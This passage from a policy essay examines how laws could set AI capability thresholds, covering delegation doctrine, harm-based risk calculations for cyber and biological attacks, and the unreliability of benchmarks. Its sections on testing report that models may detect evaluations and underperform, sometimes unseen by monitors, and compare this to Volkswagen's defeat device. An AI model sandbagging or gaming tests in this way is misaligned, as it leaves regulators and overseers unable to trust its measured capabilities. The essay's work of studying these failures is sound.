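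The "major questions" doctrine is mainly a risk for agencies that claim broad new powers under old laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal because the EPA relied on a little-used provision of the Clean Air Act and lacked clear authorisation from Congress for such a large step. An agency would face the same objection if it tried to license AI models under a general trade or consumer statute, but not if a new statute plainly gave it that job.

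Private bodies raise a separate difficulty. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set binding hours and wages for their competitors. A statute that covered any model failing the latest version of a named company's benchmark might have the same defect, since the company could change the law by changing its questions. But in *Consumers' Research* the Court allowed a private company to manage the fund and calculate the figures behind the charges, because the company was subordinate to the agency, which made the decisions. IVOs look similar, because they propose methods and report findings, while the Under Secretary approves the methods and the Secretary issues any order.

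Procedure may delay a new test longer than constitutional law does. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments, answer them and wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. This process takes several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several more months. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day wait adds to the delay. An agency can skip these steps for "good cause", and in October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the 30-day wait for a rule on selling AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the process by statute.

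The agency could consult the public once on a formula, which would be slower but safer. For example, it might announce that it will replace any test on which five developers' models score above 90%, and explain how it will set an equivalent threshold on the new test. Later updates would then mostly be arithmetic. The immediate trigger that Gupta and Reddie want would probably need something like this to withstand a legal challenge.

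### Limits on delegation in the European Union

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets legislators delegate only the "non-essential" elements of a law, and requires them to define the aims, content, scope and duration of the delegated power. Changing the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations probably qualifies as non-essential, because the threshold only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. The Act defines those capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Replacing that definition with a list of dangerous abilities would be harder to defend, because the Court of Justice treats political choices as essential, and deciding whether the law covers advanced models or dangerous ones is a political choice.

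EU law also restricts delegation to bodies outside the main institutions. In *Meroni* (1958), an Italian steelmaker challenged charges imposed under a scrap metal scheme run by private bodies in Brussels. The Court held that the High Authority, the Commission's forerunner, could delegate clearly defined executive tasks but not a wide discretion to make policy. The Court applied the principle less strictly in the *Short Selling* case (2014), where Britain objected to an EU financial agency's power to ban certain trades in an emergency. It upheld the power because the legislation set detailed conditions for using it.

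The AI Office is part of the Commission, so *Meroni* does not prevent it from writing tests. An independent EU testing agency could probably run a test and rule on the result under set criteria. It could not decide for itself how much danger is tolerable, and that decision should in any case be made by politicians rather than experts.

The EU's other route is harmonised standards, technical documents that the private standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to have complied with the law, and the AI Act extends this presumption to providers of general-purpose models. In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court of Justice held that such a standard is part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. Two non-profit groups relied on this ruling in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) when they asked for free access to standards for toys,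 which are normally sold. The Court agreed that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure.

Public access to a standard helps anyone who has to obey it, but is awkward when the standard contains a test. If the test questions are part of the law, the public has a strong claim to see them, and developers can then train their models on those questions.

### Secret tests and captured testers

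Secrecy is also a problem in the United States. The FRONTIER Act exempts IVO reports held by the Under Secretary from freedom-of-information requests, and the versions developers publish can omit trade secrets and security details. A developer has no good way to dispute a failed result if it cannot see the test.

A technical body could publish the ability it tests, the scoring method, the threshold and old questions while keeping the current questions secret, much as driving examiners publish the syllabus and the passing mark but not the route. In a dispute, independent experts with security clearance could inspect the current questions. That would satisfy most of the need for notice, since a developer mainly has to know what its model must not be able to do. Secrecy fits European law less easily if the questions have legal force, so the standard should describe the test and leave the questions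 to whoever runs it.

Industry influence is harder to deal with, because developers employ many of the people who know how to test their models. In Illinois, developers also choose and pay their auditors, and Bullock expects those auditors to compete to cause the least trouble, with only the uncertain threat of a lawsuit to restrain them. The FRONTIER Act removes most of that threat by making licensed IVOs immune from claims over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

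The bill relies on the licence instead. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate protections, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives IVOs an incentive to be strict, but it works only if somebody else discovers what the IVO missed. The Under Secretary can order a fresh assessment to check the findings, so the arrangement depends on a government office knowing enough to suspect a mistake. Gupta and Reddie would also keep evaluators independent of developers and involve outside researchers and civil society in governing the tests. They concede that this would make capture harder but would not remove the politics.

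It is doubtful that the US government can staff such an office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, points out that only a single line in the bill's definitions establishes the Under Secretary's position. The bill authorises no money for the office and no special power to hire technical experts. The earlier draft gave much of this work to CAISI, with $100 million a year. The new bill does not mention CAISI, which had recently lost two senior figures, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano. An official would have 180 days to set up an office and complete three rulemakings.

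Bullock responds to worries about capacity by arguing that governments acquire expertise by doing the work, and would have none if they waited for a crisis. He admits that the Commerce Department may not make it a priority. Congress could also pay for the capacity separately. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would require the department to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days. These are good reasons to fund a testing body, but they don't justify a bill that creates one without a budget. The bill would also block new state requirements on the same subjects, so states could not make up for a weak federal office.

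Established standards bodies have the expertise but are slow. CEN and CENELEC fell well behind schedule on the standards for high-risk AI systems, which was a main reason the EU decided to postpone those rules. They work by consensus among many national bodies and companies, which suits products that change little in ten years, such as plugs and toys. For general-purpose models, the Commission instead had independent experts draft the Code of Practice. This took about ten months, which is quick for a legal document but still slow for a benchmark.

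Any of these bodies may miss a deadline, so the law should specify what happens if one does. The final version of California's SB 1047 had a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027, but kept the original number in force until the agency acted. A capability law could likewise keep an outdated test in force until the body replaces it. As leading models passed the old threshold, the law would come to cover nearly all of them, and developers would have a strong reason to want a better test quickly. If the test lapsed instead, they would have a reason to delay its replacement.

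## The case for defining the harm and working back to the capability

A technical body can hold a threshold at the same level while the tests change, but it still needs a reason for choosing that level. It could base the level on the harm the law is meant to prevent. Legislators would decide how many deaths or how much damage is too much, and specialists would then work out how capable a model has to be before it poses a risk of causing that much harm.

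### Why start from the harm

These laws aim to prevent deaths and damage, and courts are used to dealing with both. Judges routinely value destroyed property, and in negligence cases they have long decided whether an accident was foreseeable. They have no such experience with terms like "hardened targets" or "meaningful uplift".

People who apply capability wording also tend to fall back on the harm behind it. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers models that "significantly help" skilled teams. Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026 the company conceded that, on a literal reading, "many models already" did so. But it thought this reading missed the risks the policy was about, so it did not treat the threshold as crossed. That may have been sensible, but the company needed an idea of the harm to interpret its own wording.

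A common unit of harm also lets regulators treat different dangers consistently. If one committee sets a threshold for hacking and another sets one for biology, they may tolerate very different amounts of harm without noticing. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators once limited the risks of a rocket launch separately, at 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulators later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, so a launch company can accept more of one risk if it reduces another. A limit on harm also leaves developers free to choose their safeguards.

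Legislators would still have to pick the limit, and the limits used in other industries vary too widely to give much guidance. Across the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

### How the calculation works

Anterola and colleagues use the formula from the first section, which multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. In that section's invented example, the model raised attempts from 1,000 to 1,500 a year and their success rate from 1% to 2%, which increased the yearly harm from $100 million to $300 million.

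Successful attacks rise from 10 to 30 in this example. If the developer could keep all the new attackers away from the model, the original 1,000 attempts would still succeed 2% of the time, resulting in 20 successful attacks. Excluding newcomers therefore prevents only half of the added harm, because the original attackers now succeed more often.

The method then adjusts for how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's online service has a factor of 1. Anterola and colleagues assume a factor of 2 for a model that anyone can download, since users can copy it and remove its safeguards. They assume a factor between 0.45 and 0.6 for a service with safety filters, depending on the type of attacker. If only vetted customers have access, the factor falls to 0.001 for low-skilled criminals and 0.09 for the most capable states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

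The model in the example would thus add $400 million a year in harm if released as a download and, at a factor of 0.6, $120 million if offered behind filters. Starting from harm has the advantage of distinguishing these releases, which a pure capability threshold treats alike. However, nobody has yet checked the assumed factors against data on how well such safeguards work.

### A yearly total and a single incident

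The $1 billion figure in the state laws applies to a single incident, whereas the $300 million in the example is the total for 30 attacks costing $10 million each, so the two are not directly comparable. A hundred times as many attacks would cost $30 billion in total, but each would still fall far below the statutory figure. Conversely, a model that created a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster would add only $100 million to expected annual harm, even though the laws are meant to prevent exactly that kind of disaster.

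Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion a year only as a rough reference point, but their own figures show how much the mismatch matters. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview (April 2026) would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. Of the ten kinds of attack they consider, only disrupting critical infrastructure and compromising systems on a national scale cost more than $1 billion on average. Their assumptions, multiplied out, imply that the model would add one successful attack of these two kinds about every 380 years. They also imply an additional attack on a widely used software supplier about every three years, at an average cost of $500 million, though the worst of those might exceed $1 billion.

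The same model is therefore 68 times over the threshold if the test is a year's total harm, but may be under it if the test is a single billion-dollar incident. Whether one such attack in 380 years would be enough depends on the meaning of "material", which the statutes do not define.

Legislators could bring the two closer by counting small harms together. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out that EU rules already require financial companies to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause. They also suggest borrowing from the way banks monitor fraud. A bank expects some losses every month and investigates when they rise abnormally. An AI law could likewise respond to an unusual increase in harm, even if no single event stood out.

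### The results for cyberattacks

Cybercrime is the field with the best data, and Anterola and colleagues quantified every part of their formula. The table gives the yearly harm that a model like Mythos Preview would add, for three estimates of the global cost of cybercrime without AI.

| Who can use the model | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
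| Anyone, as a download | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through an online service | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

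The totals are less reliable than they look. The paper sets the numbers for the ten kinds of attack so that they add up to $500 billion, and about 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other common crimes. It also assumes that AI gives defenders no help. If better defences cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from common crimes, the figure for public access would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

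Other choices make the estimate too low. The totals count only the harm from additional attacks. They leave out the harm from improving attacks that would have happened anyway, which was half of the added harm in the invented example. The paper assumes 50,000 attempted ransomware attacks on large companies a year, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each. If the model raised that success rate to 60%, the rate the paper assumes for new attempts, it would add another $20 billion in harm a year.

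The 60% comes from tests that Britain's AI Security Institute runs on a simulated corporate network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts. The paper also multiplies estimated success rates for each stage of such an attack, which gives 8.4%. It leaves the sevenfold difference as an open question.

They use the same simulation for their proposed threshold, a minimum "floor" for all developers. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, using up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). No model had done so before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did it twice in ten attempts, in the same month as Mythos Preview. OpenAI applied safeguards under its own framework, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply.

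The proposal would require the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run couldn't decide the matter. This doesn't work, because a single success always puts the lower end of the proposed Clopper–Pearson interval above zero. For one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.25%. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of meeting this requirement in ten attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred. Requiring the lower end to exceed 1% would solve the problem of the lucky run, but somebody would then have to defend the 1%, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

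A larger difficulty for the harm-based approach is that this floor does not come from the harm calculation. Its stated justification "does not depend on the dollar calculation" and rests on the observed change from no completed attacks to some. If a model never completed the simulated attack and the other assumptions stayed the same, it would still add about $49.9 billion a year in harm, mostly by helping with phishing and fraud. Working back from $1 billion a year would therefore put the threshold far lower, and it might cover any chatbot that writes a convincing phishing email.

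The paper also proposes higher levels for finding unknown software flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets without help. These levels matter more now because an automated system called TitanCA had already found 203 unknown flaws in open-source software when the paper was written, and OpenAI's Astra has since broken out of a hardened browser.

### Too little evidence for biology

The same formula does not produce a threshold in biology, because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no record from which to estimate the number of attempts, the success rate or the harm. Experts can offer estimates, but nobody can check them against events.

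The formula still helps show which evidence would matter. An attacker has to complete several stages, including planning, obtaining materials, producing a weapon and releasing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly and then a 2% chance of completing everything else, for an overall chance of 1%. A model that made the planning perfect would raise this only to 2%. Much existing testing covers the early stages, where models already do very well. On a test of practical virology knowledge, leading models scored about 52%, against 22% for experts, but producing a weapon takes more than this knowledge.

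This reassurance has limits. If an attacker has two independent ways to obtain materials, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Laboratory robots and AI tools for designing biological molecules may also make the physical stages easier.

Anthropic's trials, in which people plan an attack with and without a model, come closer to covering the whole process. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so these differences may be due to chance. Opus 4.6 may also have detected that it was being tested and given less help as a result.

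Anterola and colleagues therefore describe only what a future floor might look like. It would apply when expert estimates, combined in a simulation, showed that a model multiplied the chance of a completed attack by a set ratio, perhaps two, mainly by helping with the hardest stages. A ratio is an odd choice for a method based on expected harm. Koessler and colleagues warn against it, noting that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Similarly, doubling a one-in-a-million chance of an attack adds far less expected harm than doubling a 1% chance of the same attack.

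### A speed limit for AI research

The third danger is that AI will take over the work of improving AI, so that models advance faster than people can understand them or prepare defences. No single route leads from this to harm, and Anterola and colleagues do not try to calculate one. They instead propose a threshold based on speed. A model crosses it if it makes AI progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

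The first step is to measure progress. The authors use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and can take in new ones as old ones become saturated. The second is to fix a normal rate from a past period, such as 2018 to 2024. The period has to stay fixed, because a rolling average would rise along with the acceleration it was supposed to detect. The third is to compare a company's new model with one that it released at least three months earlier:

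speed = (new score − old score) ÷ time between releases

If this is five times the normal rate or more, the company has crossed the threshold.

Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. The comparison was with Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 and come out 134 days earlier, because Mythos Preview's immediate predecessor was only two months old. Anthropic's models had previously taken 357 days to gain the same 16 points. Progress was therefore about 2.66 times as fast as normal (357 ÷ 134), and Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

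The figure of five comes from OpenAI's framework. Anthropic's requires only a doubling of the normal speed, but over a full year. Both amount to twelve months of extra progress, because a company gains that much by moving at twice the normal speed for twelve months or at five times the normal speed for three months.

The equivalence does not hold for speeds in between. A company that worked at four times the normal speed for a year would make three years of extra progress, three times the amount in either framework, without crossing the proposed threshold. At the pace of Mythos Preview, a company would gain an extra year in about 220 days. A better threshold would be a year of extra progress, however long the company took to make it.

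The test also reacts late, because a model's score reflects the work that went into building it and not the research it will do afterwards. A company could lower its measured speed by delaying a release, so auditors would need to see models that it uses only internally. The index cannot show whether AI caused the acceleration or the company bought more chips. The paper argues that unusually fast progress may call for more caution whatever the cause. That is reasonable, but it moves the threshold even further from a definition of harm. None of the paper's three thresholds, including the unfinished one for biology, is worked back from a stated amount of tolerable harm.

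### Does a ban on outcomes come too late?

A lawyer might object to defining the harm first, because nobody can prove that a developer broke a ban on "AI that causes a catastrophe" until the catastrophe has happened. If the law bans AI that causes human extinction, nobody will be left to enforce it. Before any catastrophe, a developer can get as close to disaster as it likes and say that it expected none, much as multinationals arrange their taxes to stay just within the law. European data protection law avoids this problem by letting regulators fine a company for poor security before anyone has stolen its data.

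Supporters can reply that the state laws refer to a "foreseeable and material risk", which exists before any harm does. This answers the literal objection, but it makes these laws less familiar to courts than they first appeared. A judge in a negligence case usually looks back at an accident and asks whether the defendant should have foreseen it. Under these laws, the judge would have to decide whether an accident that has not happened, and may have no precedent, is likely enough to matter.

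Gomez and colleagues found that most duties to report incidents under the AI Act and California's SB 53 begin only after harm has occurred. If someone steals a model's files, for instance, SB 53 does not require a report until harm follows. The developer may never learn of that harm, because it would happen on someone else's computers or in someone else's laboratory. International health rules are stricter about the worst diseases, requiring a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would similarly require immediate escalation when a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, when someone steals its files or when its developer loses control of it.

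Drink-driving law aims to prevent crashes, but a police officer doesn't have to estimate the chance that a particular driver will crash. Legislators looked at how alcohol affects that chance and set a limit on blood alcohol, which an officer can measure at the roadside. An AI law could likewise start from the harm it aims to prevent and use it to justify a capability threshold that applies before anyone gets hurt. Setting that threshold requires a reasonably good estimate of how capability affects harm, and so far only cybersecurity has even a rough one.

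### Who makes the estimate

A developer that loses money when the estimated risk is high has a reason to estimate it low. Koessler and colleagues favour using risk estimates but accept that companies could exploit the uncertainty to get the answer they want and give it "an added veneer of plausibility". Suppose an attack has five stages that must all succeed, and an honest assessor gives each a 50% chance. The overall chance is about 3.1%. If the developer argues each stage down to 40%, where no single change looks unreasonable, the overall estimate falls by about two-thirds, to 1%.

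Setting the limit in advance helps a little, because a company can't wait to see its estimate and then decide that this much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues also suggest asking a different outside expert about each stage, so that no single expert can steer the total. Each expert would need to assume that the attacker had completed the earlier stages, since a team skilled enough to get that far is more likely to manage the next one. Without that assumption, the total would be too low even if every expert was honest. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes a more formal solution, a Bayesian network, which is a map of how the probability of each event depends on others. It can include the effect of defences, but it needs many more estimates, each of which could be disputed.

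Ordinary forecasters eventually face their mistakes, as when an insurer that underestimates floods loses money. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts who saw no equivalent check for AI catastrophes, because the events have not happened. Participants also noted that many current estimates are effectively minimums, since they cover only the scenarios that somebody thought to model. Such an estimate can be good evidence that a model is too dangerous but is poor evidence that it is safe. A law could therefore let a high estimate trigger extra duties without letting a low one cancel duties that a capability test had already triggered.

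It would also help if a regulator, rather than the developer, supplied most of the numbers. The regulator could publish the list of attacks to consider, the baseline and the harm per success, and the developer would supply its test results and evidence about its safeguards. Someone independent would still have to check that evidence, and workshop participants warned against letting the same organisation advise a developer and then audit it. Choosing the tolerable amount of harm is a separate task. The experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems (2025)* generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. The legislature has to make the final choice in a statute, but it could first publish the calculation and let people who would bear the risk object to it.

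## Whether tests can measure capability well enough to carry legal weight

Legislators can derive a capability threshold from a tolerable amount of harm, describe it in words, or leave it to experts, but someone still has to test a model and decide whether it has crossed the threshold. A court could rely on the result if the test still distinguished dangerous models from harmless ones at the time of the dispute, and if a second tester would get roughly the same result. Many tests from 2025 and 2026 did not meet the first condition, and hardly anyone has checked whether tests meet the second.

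### How long the tests last

The most durable test of a dangerous ability is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes as the biosecurity group's flagship effort of that year. Its 322 questions each describe a laboratory experiment and ask, for instance, what went wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48%, according to the tracking site TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, and SecureBio measured 52% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 56% for Astra, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1. There is still plenty of room above 58%, but expert virologists averaged only 22%, so a legal threshold set at the expert average would now cover all of these models.

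Other biology tests have become outdated faster. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that two of three main benchmarks were largely saturated, with the virology test as the exception. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four tests it uses for its High level in biology. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) report slightly more encouraging results in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. They found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, but a harder group still does, and recent gains are concentrated in that group.

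Hacking tests become too easy for new models faster than other capability tests do. On Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions released in 2024, TakeOverBench lists a score of 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the company's system card. ExploitBench followed in May 2026, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for its successor, Astra. A new Claude Mythos model also completed every cyberattack simulation in the test suite of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations from Britain's AI safety agency*. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last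 for years "are saturated in months".

A saturated test can mislead a regulator because models with different capabilities can get similarly high scores on it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that early comparisons of GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview relied partly on nearly saturated benchmarks. The two models looked similar until harder tests showed that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

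Anthropic has stopped running its automated tests of AI research ability because recent models beat the best human results on many of them. It now relies mostly on its own staff's judgment of whether a model could replace them. It also has an internal test, CoBench, in which a model sees a past snapshot of the company's code and messages and must diagnose problems that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Outsiders could not repeat this test without access to the company's files.

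| Test | Published | Earlier score | Latest score | Do developers still rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 2025 | 48% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 58% (Claude Mythos 5.1) | Yes |
| Cybench | 2024 | 55% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 100% (Claude Mythos Preview) | Not in Anthropic's September 2026 card |
| ExploitBench | May 2026 | 78.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 100% (GPT-6 Astra) | Yes, but OpenAI added newer flaws |
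| Anthropic's Firefox 147 test | 2026 | 88% (Claude Mythos 5) | 98% (Claude Mythos 5.1) | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | August 2024 | 74.9% (about August 2025) | 80.9% (February 2026) | OpenAI stopped reporting it |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 2025 | 23.3% | 80.3%, eight months later | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation; Anthropic still reports it |

A statute that named one of the hacking tests would have been out of date before most legislatures could amend it.

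### How a respected test failed

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified with great care, having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. The test asked models to fix real faults in open-source software, and OpenAI used it to help track autonomous ability under its safety framework. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company abandoned the test in February 2026.

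The company had audited the 138 problems that one of its older models could not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the automatic grader required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so correct fixes that used any other name failed. In another, the instructions described one bug, but the grader checked for fixes to three.

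These percentages come to about 82 faulty problems out of 500, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best models scored 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement did not exist. No model could honestly have reached a legal threshold of 85%.

Some models solved the faulty problems anyway because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth six percentage points. In one of these, it recalled a detail from the software's release notes that the grader required but the instructions left out. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce an original repair, or the exact text of a problem, for at least some tasks. Faulty grading lowered scores and memory raised them, so nobody could work out a model's real ability from the total.

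OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but retracted the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken. A human-supervised automated review counted 200 broken tasks, while human engineers counted 249. Some graders were too strict, and others let incomplete repairs pass.

These were coding tests, which a grader can score by running the program, but grading a plan for a laboratory experiment takes much more judgment. Anthropic is dropping a biology test partly because its automatic scoring could reject valid answers and accept some that would not work in a laboratory.

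### Why two testers can get different scores

Even a sound test gives only an estimate. Suppose that the law draws its line at 50% and a model completes 55 of 100 tasks. If the tasks are a fair sample of the ability, the 95% range for the model's true success rate is roughly

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of tasks. Here the range runs from about 45% to 65%, so nobody can say which side of the line the model is on. With 1,000 tasks and the same success rate, it narrows to between 52% and 58%, and the model is over.

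Dangerous-capability tests tend to be small. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's virology score as 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3. That narrow margin appears to reflect how much the score varied when the model answered the same 322 questions again. If the questions are treated as a sample of practical virology, the margin could be as wide as five points. A court would have to know whether the statute refers to the score on that test or the skill it is intended to measure.

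A test's threshold can depend on a small sample. OpenAI set an indicative threshold for one troubleshooting test at 36.4%, the 80th percentile among 12 experts, so the scores of the top two or three people largely determined it.

Minor software changes can also affect which models a legal threshold covers. When Anthropic updated its version of the virology test, Claude Opus 5 went from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 from 56% to 59%. The company regards these shifts as meaningless, and for its purposes they probably are, but a legal threshold of 57% would have covered only Opus 5 under the old software and only Mythos 5 under the new.

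Testers also differ in how they elicit a model's capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what developers disclosed about their methods. One developer counted a hacking challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts worked, while others mentioned no comparable practice. A model with a 10% chance of solving each challenge in a single attempt would score about 72% under the 12-attempt rule.

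The way refusals are scored can determine whether a model crosses a capability threshold. On OpenAI's 60-question test of hands-on biology knowledge, where the threshold is 80%, Astra scored 63% with refusals counted as wrong. OpenAI also counted every refusal as correct, as a cautious upper limit, which raised the score to 90%. Leaving refusals out would give about 86%. Deciding what counts as a refusal also takes judgment, since SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes announced a refusal and then did part of the task.

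A model's score depends on how much time, money and equipment it gets. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 completed an average of 11.8 out of 16 steps without intervention, and 12.6 when the software told it to keep trying whenever it stopped early. In another Anthropic test, models and people designed RNA sequences. Each model had two hours and a million tokens, and the people had two to three hours. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong, puts the price of those tokens at $50 and estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. If so, the comparison understates what the model could do for an attacker with a larger budget. OpenAI says its own results are a lower bound.

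Contamination, the leak of test material into training, has the opposite effect and inflates scores. According to noze, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on flaws from June to August 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 11.5%. Some of the drop may be because the newer flaws were harder. Private questions help, but a test can still give away clues to its answers. OpenAI used unpublished data for a test in which models had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target. Early versions of Astra inferred that each group had only one right answer from the words "single_true", which had been left in the name of a setting.

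A developer can also train a model for a kind of task without showing it the test. The research organisation METR, which examined Mythos 5.1 before release, was impressed by its results on a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the model specifically for such tasks. This kind of training is an ordinary example of the Goodhart effect, because companies want high scores and can get them this way without cheating.

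The last source of error is the most awkward for a law, because the model itself may behave differently in a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that models are increasingly likely to identify some tasks as tests and to act differently than in ordinary use. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform when instructed to, without its monitors noticing, though this does not show that Astra holds back on its own. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no deliberate underperformance in Mythos 5.1. Still, a low score is weaker evidence of safety if the model could have produced it on purpose.

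### What the law did about Volkswagen

Car regulators have dealt with a product that could detect its official test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that used signs such as the steering wheel's position to detect when the car was on a test bench, and then ran the full pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

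American law already banned any "defeat device", meaning a part or program that makes pollution controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet, with narrow exceptions such as protecting the engine. Manufacturers also had to disclose every program that altered the controls and explain why it was needed. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, on top of civil settlements worth far more.

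Europe, which had enforced a similar ban poorly, changed its test. From September 2017, new types of car had to pass on real roads as well as in the laboratory. The rules at first allowed road emissions of 2.1 times the laboratory limit, partly because portable equipment is less accurate. A 2018 regulation let the European Commission test cars already on sale and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that software which improves pollution control during approval tests is a defeat device, even if the improvement occasionally occurs on the road.

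An AI law could borrow the disclosure rule almost unchanged. It could forbid any training or setting that makes a model perform worse on an official test than it can in use, unless the developer discloses the training or setting and gives testers a version of the model without it. Ordinary safety training lowers scores because the model refuses dangerous questions, but it would fall under this exception. OpenAI and Anthropic already test versions that refuse less.

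The comparison is weaker in two respects. First, Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deceptive code, and investigators could find it. A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so a law that punished only deliberate cheating would not cover this. Second, regulators caught Volkswagen by measuring the same emissions on the road. Testers can approximate a road test for hacking by having a model attack copies of real systems, but they cannot let someone try to make a pathogen to check whether the model's test score was right.

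### Repairing the tests

The obvious way to prevent contamination is to keep test questions secret and change them often. OpenAI's three new biology tests use unpublished results from laboratory experiments, so a model cannot have read the answers. But outsiders cannot check secret questions. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its tasks were public, and a secret test with the same faults might produce wrong results for years. Publishing retired questions would at least let a developer challenge a past result. OpenAI also argues that AI models now make such faults much easier to find.

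*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats saturation and contamination as permanent problems and proposes a standing institution that refreshes its tests faster than anyone can game them. Such an institution would suit a law that names a capability and leaves the test to a technical body.

Combining several tests limits the effect of an error in any one of them, but how much it helps depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose that each of four tests correctly flags a dangerous model 90% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 10% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If the law requires only one positive result, it will wrongly cover 34% of harmless models. If it requires all four, it will miss 34% of dangerous ones. Requiring three out of four misses about 5% of dangerous models and wrongly covers fewer than 1% of harmless ones.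 OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology with three of its four tests above their thresholds, though it has not announced three as a fixed rule. In practice the errors won't be independent, because a model that refuses biology questions will score low on all four tests.

Statisticians can also combine tests question by question. Item response theory, which Ellison and colleagues used, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model together. In its simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is

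1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*b* − *θ*))

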